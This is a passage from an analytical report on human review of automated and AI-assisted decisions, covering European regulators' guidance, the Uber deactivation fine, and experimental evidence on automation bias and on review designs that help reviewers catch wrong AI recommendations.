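The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) focuses more on the reviewer's working conditions, including whether reviewers can use information that the algorithm lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer quickly notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who could see only the algorithm's data would have no basis for disagreeing with the flag.

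Formal authority to override a system may also have little effect in practice. When Polish job centres introduced a system for profiling unemployed people, a handbook told staff that the software recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct the profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff were allowed to override the algorithm but rarely did, and doing so carried a personal risk that accepting its output did not.

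The Dutch authority sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it regards daily quotas as a warning sign. It also warns against telling reviewers to serve the organisation's interests, for example when an insurer's agent tells them not to rule in favour of policyholders too often. If no single person understands both the subject and the algorithm, the authority suggests using a team. On training, the document cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

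The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced that the consultation had led to guidance, published in July 2025. The consultation document says it is not a checklist, and a company could fall short on one point and still have a meaningful review. AESIA's advice to keep a human in the loop for high-risk systems isn't binding either.

The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that many companies don't recognise when their decisions are solely automated. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it collected evidence from more than 30 employers about the software they use to screen applicants. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions, without all the safeguards the law requires.

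An employer can leave some decisions unreviewed in good faith. If software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 50, everyone the company hires will have had a human review, but the other 950 applicants will have been rejected without one. The ICO says that employers who rely on human involvement must apply it to every candidate at a given stage of hiring.

The ICO's exercise was not an audit and the employers volunteered for it, so the findings don't show how common the problem is across the economy. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more confident of their compliance than most, which makes the result more worrying.

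These tests all concern decisions about individuals, and no regulator has issued a comparable test for approving rules. Most of the criteria would also suit a policy change, but an organisation that uses them this way does so voluntarily.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts and for failing to inform drivers properly about it. The fine, the second-largest issued under the GDPR, shows how severely regulators can treat software that applies rules directly to people.

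The case began in France, where a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It examined practices between 2018 and 2022, when Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber suspended some drivers when its systems determined that they had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and the authority found that the software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

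Under these rules, as under the retailer's change (c), the software closes an account when a measurement crosses a threshold. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch regulator on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the legal reasoning. The deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them, and they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money.

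The GDPR allows a company to rate its drivers and remove the bad ones. Uber's violation was in how it handled each driver who crossed a threshold. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Uber chose its thresholds carelessly, and choosing them well would not have helped. The authority could have reached the same finding even if a committee of lawyers, engineers and driver representatives had approved the rating rule in advance.

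Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total.

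If Uber proves its point about permanent deactivations, the temporary ones will still be in dispute. The question would then be whether a short suspension significantly affects a driver. The regulators have a strong case that it does, because the driver's income from the platform stops at once.

Uber also says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a person should have looked at the decisions first. Under Article 22, a chance to object afterwards is enough only if one of the exceptions applies. Under the UK rules in force since February 2026, a company could probably defend a similar system if it had a valid legal basis, told drivers about the decisions and gave them access to a person who could reverse those decisions.

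The retailer's suspensions raise the same concern on a smaller scale. Most suspended shoppers will buy elsewhere, and the law may not treat their suspension as a significant effect. But a trader who sells through the retailer's site would lose income, much as Uber's drivers did. The ICO's draft advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify who would suffer a serious effect and who would not. Before the new threshold takes effect, a reviewer of change (c) should therefore find out how many of the 5,000 accounts belong to traders.

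Uber has appealed and is still contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million that arose from the same French complaint. The new fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, under a legal maximum of 4%, and may well be reduced. Almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced to date had been annulled or was under challenge, according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land.

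## How often do human reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

A reviewer can meet every legal test of meaningful involvement and still approve a wrong recommendation. In three studies that measured this, people followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it. Students in a flight simulator did not follow about 35% of an automated aid's wrong instructions. Radiologists gave the right answer on 20% to 46% of mammograms when an AI system suggested a wrong one. Child-welfare workers rejected 43% of the mistaken flags caused by a computer fault. The tasks differ too much to compare strictly, and none involved approving a policy change.

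### Following, missing and rejecting

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Suppose the retailer's AI system recommends suspending accounts at a fraud score of 0.80, but a backtest in the same folder shows that this would suspend the accounts of 1,500 honest customers. A manager who approves the change anyway, because the system recommended it, commits the first error. Now suppose the AI's draft DPIA for the support chats omits the passport photos that customers attached. A reviewer who could have opened a few chats but relied on the draft commits the second error.

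People can also reject correct advice. Researchers call this tendency *algorithm aversion*, and it often starts after someone sees the system make a mistake.

Reviewers sometimes accept wrong recommendations and sometimes reject right ones, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of review quality. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 20 at random will stop two bad changes on average and block 18 good ones. A reviewer who rejects 12, including eight of the wrong ones, will stop eight bad changes and block only four good ones. A useful study therefore has to show whether people reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

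### The flight simulator

The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

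The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without one missed only 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

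These students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though they had reliable instruments in front of them. So a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would probably do little to help a compliance officer catch wrong recommendations.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid did better, but the results in the NASA report are more mixed. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83, and students without it to 72. Students with the aid did worse on the other 12 events but still had more correct responses overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

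At these rates, students would do worse with the aid than without it once it failed on about one event in five, assuming that they didn't change their behaviour and that every mistake was equally harmful. The second assumption is unrealistic for policy changes. One bad rule can do more harm than many good ones prevent, so an AI system could improve most of a company's rules and still leave the company worse off.

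Aviation Today (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students had ten minutes of full practice and took part for course credit, so trained professionals might do better.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In a 2023 experiment, professionals did better only if they were very experienced, and even they got most of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

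| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced radiologists. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, that the effect on highly experienced radiologists was surprising.

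The radiologists saw simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The experiment therefore measured how they responded to advice, not how a working system performs. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures don't show how the same radiologists would have done without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, in which case the gap between the columns overstates the harm compared with using no AI.

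Still, companies adopt software in a similar order. A compliance team might try a drafting tool on ten simple changes, find no mistakes, and then move on to harder ones. The team would then have the same reason to trust the tool as the radiologists had after their first ten mammograms.

### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the earlier research. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as in advance review.

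The results use a measure called Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. A positive number means the combination did better.

| People with AI compared with | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, for choices between set options | −0.27 |
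| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

So AI helped people, but on average the two together were less accurate than whichever was better alone. The last two rows matter most for choosing a reviewer. One of the pooled studies used the same interface for different tasks and gave people advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. At classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advice, which was better than either alone.

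Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when to ignore it. If this holds for compliance work, the same reviewer could improve one part of a policy change and make another worse. GPT-5.5 did well on Virgolin and colleagues' questions about the AI Act, and a manager who had never read the Act would probably make its answers worse by editing them. The same manager may have much more information than the model about what customers write in support chats.

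The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the studies, and covered 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. But because the two analyses agree, the pattern is unlikely to be due to one generation of software.

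An average of this kind isn't enough to decide whether to have a reviewer. It compares overall performance, so a reviewer who makes five trivial recommendations worse but stops one disastrous one would lower the average and still be well worth employing. Where the law requires a person to take part in a decision, the AI can't decide alone, so the comparison with people working alone is more relevant.

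### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system and found that they did not (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same team, gives the detailed figures.

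The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany do a timed addition task and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would work hard or repay. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out. The researchers then recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version, and a third had the generic version. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

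Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. The generic system, which strongly favoured men, led the professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with either system as without one.

Yet these people hardly followed the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Centre's behavioural research team, said that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice", and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

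The professionals mostly ignored the generic system's advice, but it still reversed the direction of discrimination. The system favored the same gender whenever a pair included a man and a woman. Its influence was too weak to decide most individual cases, but it changed the overall result because the professionals made over 5,700 choices with its advice. A company that looked only at how often its staff disagreed with the AI would have thought their oversight was strong, even though they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one.

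Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Their willingness to put the company first is a concern for changes like the retailer's plan to train a model on support chats, where the company gains and the customers bear the risk. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is.

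The experiment was also artificial. The professionals never met the applicants, and the sums at stake were a few euros. The professionals saw only the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, so they had little basis for noticing its mistakes.

### Child-welfare workers who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a real workplace that used a faulty tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for predicted risk to the children. Staff then decided whether to investigate. The tool labelled the calls with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as "mandatory" investigations, though a worker could decline one with a supervisor's approval.

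The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong data. One cause was a database fault that returned zeros in place of a family's records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their main analysis covers 11,802 calls, excluding those that the law required staff to investigate.

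The workers were good at avoiding omission errors. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the rest. Among calls whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory investigation, they investigated about the same share no matter how low the displayed score was. These decisions seem to have been right, since more than half of the investigated calls with an underestimated score between 11 and 15 led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in this range.

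Workers did less well at avoiding commission errors. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were only modestly more sceptical of the wrong labels and still followed most of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers noticed scores that were too high but below the top range.

An unnecessary investigation can be very hard on a family, so this is an important weakness. But the study clearly shows that people don't simply obey the score they see. The tool also seems to have helped. The share of investigations that led to a new case or connected the family to an existing one rose from 37% before the tool was introduced to 44% afterwards.

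Differences in what people could see and do probably explain part of the contrast with the experiments.

| Who reviewed | Evidence apart from the advice | Preparation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accurate gauges and a map | Two five-minute practice trials | Steering at the same time |
| Radiologists | The mammogram | Professional training; experience varied | 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong |
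| HR and banking staff | Six facts about each applicant | 44% had over five years' experience | Small payments; invented jobs and loans |
| Hotline workers | The phone call and the county's records | Had made the same decisions without a score | Real families; approval needed to reject the highest flags |

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider two of the hotline workers' advantages important. The workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the score did not reflect it, and they had time to do so. They had also learned to make the decision before the tool existed. Workers hired later might never acquire that skill, and we can't tell from the study how well they would have done.

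Independent evidence alone isn't enough for reviewers to catch wrong recommendations, since the students and the radiologists had it too. The students were busy steering, which may explain their mistakes. The radiologists' mistakes are harder to explain, but they were looking at the same mammogram that the supposed AI had read, whereas the hotline workers had listened to callers the tool never heard. The study used past events rather than a planned experiment, so it can't show which of these differences mattered.

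The kind of mistake probably also made wrong scores easier to catch. A score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have calculated from the right data. A worker who knows that a family has a long history with the county can see that a very low score is odd. The study does not show whether the same workers would notice a flaw in the model itself, such as too much weight on poverty.

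The retailer's support manager is like the hotline worker, while a lawyer who reads only the draft DPIA is more like the bankers who had the same six facts as the AI.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Some scholars think the law relies too much on human reviewers. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.

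Green argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores to detain people recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Requiring meaningful input may not help either, because officials already have the authority to disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training.

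Green also argues that if people can't do what the rules expect of them, the rules create a false sense of security about a flawed system. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. When something goes wrong, the rules also let an agency blame the employee who approved the decision instead of the managers who bought the software.

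For the same reason, Green doubts the value of frequent overrides. If a system needs many corrections, Green says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Regulators, by contrast, treat disagreement as a sign that the review is real, and they worry when reviewers almost always agree with a system. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports Green's view, since its professionals constantly disagreed with the AI but did not remove the discrimination.

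The hotline study is harder to fit into Green's argument. Green acknowledges in half a sentence that the county's staff overrode many errors, then cites a study in which wrong advice made experts' judgements worse. The hotline workers were indeed unreliable, since they followed most of the wrong labels. But Green also claims that discretion does not improve outcomes, and here it did, because workers who looked beyond a score that was too low found families who went on to receive help.

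Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, cite Green among the sceptics but defend human oversight because it can correct errors, makes a person responsible for the outcome, and leaves room for empathy, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is caring for siblings. They admit that overseers may rely too much on the AI or lack time and knowledge, but still think it better to have the extra safeguard. They also find that the AI Act only partly supports these aims, for example because it gives too little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight.

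The last two grounds don't depend on how many errors people catch, so evidence of automation bias doesn't refute them. The two sides disagree most directly about responsibility. Corrêa and colleagues see a named overseer as someone who can answer for a decision, while Green sees someone who takes the blame for it. Who is right in a given organisation depends largely on whether the overseer had the power to refuse. At the retailer, a compliance officer can fairly answer for the new threshold if they could have stopped it, but not if they had to approve forty changes before lunch.

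Others accept the evidence and call for tests. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where tests show it fails to prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that oversight can work and calls for the AI Act to make such tests compulsory. The EDPS lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including the belief that people and machines work better together. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its advice.

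These positions are fairly close to Green's, because Green does not want to abolish human oversight. Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and show evidence that people can oversee it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The main disagreement is about what to do when nobody has tested the reviewers. Green would not let the agency use the algorithm, whereas Corrêa and colleagues would rather have an unproven safeguard than none.

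A company that has never measured how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations should side with Green on this point, at least for changes that could do serious harm. Otherwise, it will accept riskier recommendations because it expects reviewers to catch the bad ones.

### From single cases to policy changes

None of the participants in these studies had to approve a rule. The students responded to single events, the radiologists to single images, the professionals to pairs of applicants, and the hotline workers to individual calls. Green's survey also concerns how people judge an algorithm's individual results. Green's alternative requires others to approve a justification before the system is used, which is a form of advance review. The objection to reviewing cases therefore does not necessarily apply to reviewing rules, but there is no direct evidence that reviewing rules works better.

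A policy committee might catch more wrong recommendations than the students did. The students faced 100 events in a little over an hour, while a committee can spend a week on one change. Earlier research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure to more reliance on automated advice, and finds less automation bias among people who must answer to others for their decisions. A rule also lasts long enough for several experts to examine it.

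Other differences make a policy change harder to review. The same research links complex tasks to more reliance on the advice, and reviewing a new retention rule is more complex than reading a gauge. The students could see every event that the aid missed by looking at the screen, but nothing in a draft DPIA shows that an obligation is missing. The models in Zheng and colleagues' test missed many risks, so omission errors may well be the larger danger in policy work.

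Reviewers may also make opposite mistakes about different parts of the same proposal. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of automation bias involve questions whose answers a person could find out, such as what is wrong with an engine. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do. A policy change usually raises both kinds of question. If the pattern holds, the reviewer of change (c) would be too quick to accept the AI's statement of the law and to reject its estimate of future fraud.

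Reviewing a policy also concentrates the risk of a mistake in one decision. Suppose analysts separately reviewed the 1,500 wrongful suspensions at the retailer and caught 43% of them, the rate at which hotline workers rejected wrong labels. They would save 645 accounts. A single reviewer with the same success rate who judged the threshold would have a 43% chance of saving all 1,500 and a 57% chance of saving none. The average is the same, but the company can't rely on it because it makes this choice only once.

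Reviewers who are good at judging individual cases may still not notice that a rule is broken. The hotline workers corrected many wrong scores one at a time, but apparently did not realise that the tool had a fault. Each worker saw one odd result, and finding the cause required comparing many. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

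The nearest real example of people reviewing a rule comes from England, where the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm in 2020 to adjust students' grades according to their schools' past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered most. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not have changed or stopped the algorithm even if it had found every flaw. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

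## Which ways of organising a review reduce errors?

The most promising steps are to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, to give them sources they can open, and to add a second reviewer who doesn't rely on the same AI summary. No known way of organising a review catches every wrong recommendation. In four of the experiments below, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected even under the best design. Explanations help on some tasks and mislead people on others, and there is little evidence that confidence scores or training help. The experiments used tasks such as judging criminal cases and answering quiz questions, so the effects may be larger or smaller for policy changes.

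### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a suggested answer first tend to adjust it instead of starting afresh, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the suggestion should prevent this.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave the right rating in two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the case it got wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

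Most of this gain disappeared when the people who had made their own judgement first then saw the AI's wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who saw the AI's rating at the start, and the difference could be chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong rating, but another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. A policy reviewer might similarly decide to reject a change, read the AI's case for it, and then approve it with minor conditions.

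A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. The first judgement is therefore most useful if the reviewer records it and someone else can compare it with the final one. Agudo and colleagues likewise suggest that a third party examine disagreements between the person and the AI.

The main drawback is that reviewers have to work without help at first. In the smaller experiment, people who judged on their own first also did worse when the AI was right, though not in the larger one.

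### Making the reviewer stop and think

Asking for a judgement first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

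Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to ask for it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. These last three designs worked about equally well.

| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much worse than they would have done without the AI. Across all the questions, it made almost no difference, as people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a policy change that could do serious harm, because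 wrongly rejecting a change usually does less harm than approving a dangerous one.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a company's review software.

Later tests with language models have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

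According to the paper's abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But they were clearly better only than the "what if" questions, and the difference between asking them and asking no questions could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that people who answered the assumptions questions were less likely to judge the drafts correctly than people who were given no questions. In separate interviews, however, both kinds of question often led people to return to source documents they had barely looked at.

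*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people received advice from GPT-4o on logic questions and numerical estimates. The advice was bad half the time. One version of the advice left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. They followed bad advice less often, but they also tended to follow good advice less often. A one-line reminder to verify the information worked better on the logic questions, but no design reliably helped with the estimates. The paper also warns that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

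Reviews of this research also conflict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive effect, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A pause or an extra question probably helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at the evidence.

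### Explanations and sources

A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though explanations should expose bad reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions drawn from a set of 12, each with an answer from a supposed AI system. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people could answer correctly unaided, which helps explain why so many participants accepted wrong answers.

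| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations from the AI made people more likely to agree with its answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, even though participants opened a link only about 28% of the time. People given links spent about half a minute longer on each question that the AI got wrong. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit, so a policy reviewer should probably open the sources before reading the AI's argument.

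Professionals are also susceptible. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

A small experiment on logic questions had the opposite result. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%. With explanations, people were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI alone. On visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Each version of the logic test had only 20 participants, so the size of the benefit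 is uncertain.

The results are compatible if explanations help mainly when people can check them easily. People can test the argument in a logic question using only the question itself, but they have to look elsewhere to check a fact. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

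An AI's explanation could therefore help a lawyer notice a misapplied rule, but not a false statement about what the retailer's support chats contain.

### Confidence scores and training

Confidence scores are meant to show reviewers which recommendations need more attention. The EDPS recommends them, but the experiments provide little evidence that they help. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, warning people when the AI was unsure worked no better than an explanation alone. Showing the AI's probabilities did not improve accuracy on Cohen and colleagues' logic questions. On their visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected the most mistakes, but the differences between the designs could be due to chance.

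Confidence scores are easy to display but can give reviewers false reassurance. In Alrajeh's test of legal citations, the models' confidence was high for most of their false citations. Before showing scores to reviewers, a company should check how often past recommendations with a given score were right.

Training is supposed to help reviewers recognise automation bias in themselves. Baldini, in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, a doctoral project on EU law, finds that experts widely recommend such training but describes its benefits only as "hypothesized". Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which cognitive forcing during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong but still followed most of its bad instructions.

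Reviewers need training in the law and in how the system works. But a course on automation bias takes staff time, and a company shouldn't relax its other checks just because everyone has taken the course.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites earlier research showing that several independent pieces of advice are particularly useful for improving a decision.

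Suppose the retailer's AI system proposes 100 flawed changes over several years. Each of two reviewers misses 40 of them, and one objection is enough to stop a change. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the second will miss 40% of the 40 flawed changes that the first missed, so 16 will get past both.

Now suppose that both reviewers rely on the same AI summary, which leaves out the crucial fact in 25 of the 100 cases. Neither can catch those 25. If each still misses 40 in total, each must miss 15 of the other 75, which is 20%. Both will miss the same 4% of those 75 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), or three changes. Together with the 25 that neither can catch, 28 bad changes will get through.

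| Reviewers | Missed if they work independently | Missed if they share the summary |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 16 | 28 |
| Three | 6.4 | 25.6 |

More generally, if each reviewer misses a share *m* of the flaws and the summary hides a share *q* from everyone, two reviewers both miss

q + (m − q)²/(1 − q).

If *m* is the chance that one reviewer misses a bad change, the chance that two reviewers both miss it is *m*² when the summary hides nothing. When hidden facts account for all of a reviewer's mistakes, the chance remains *m*, so the second reviewer adds nothing. At least 25 bad changes will get through however many reviewers the company adds, as long as they all use that summary. The 25 is invented and may be too low, since even the best model in Zheng and colleagues' test missed 58% of the privacy risks that agencies had recorded.

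Adding a second reviewer doubles the reviewing time and blocks more good changes. If each reviewer, again acting independently, objects to 10% of good changes, the two together will block 19%.

One way to save time is to call in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated this in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. A person and an AI judged each case separately. If they agreed, their answer stood; otherwise, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer decided. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

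But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement was almost 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. People and AI often made the same mistakes, and the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

In these data, the AI was right 77% of the time. Per 100 recommendations, reviewers would accept about eight more good ones under the arrangement than under the usual method, but also about three more bad ones. The arrangement would be the worse choice when accepting a bad recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This is true of many policy changes, so a second person should review those even if the first agrees with the AI.

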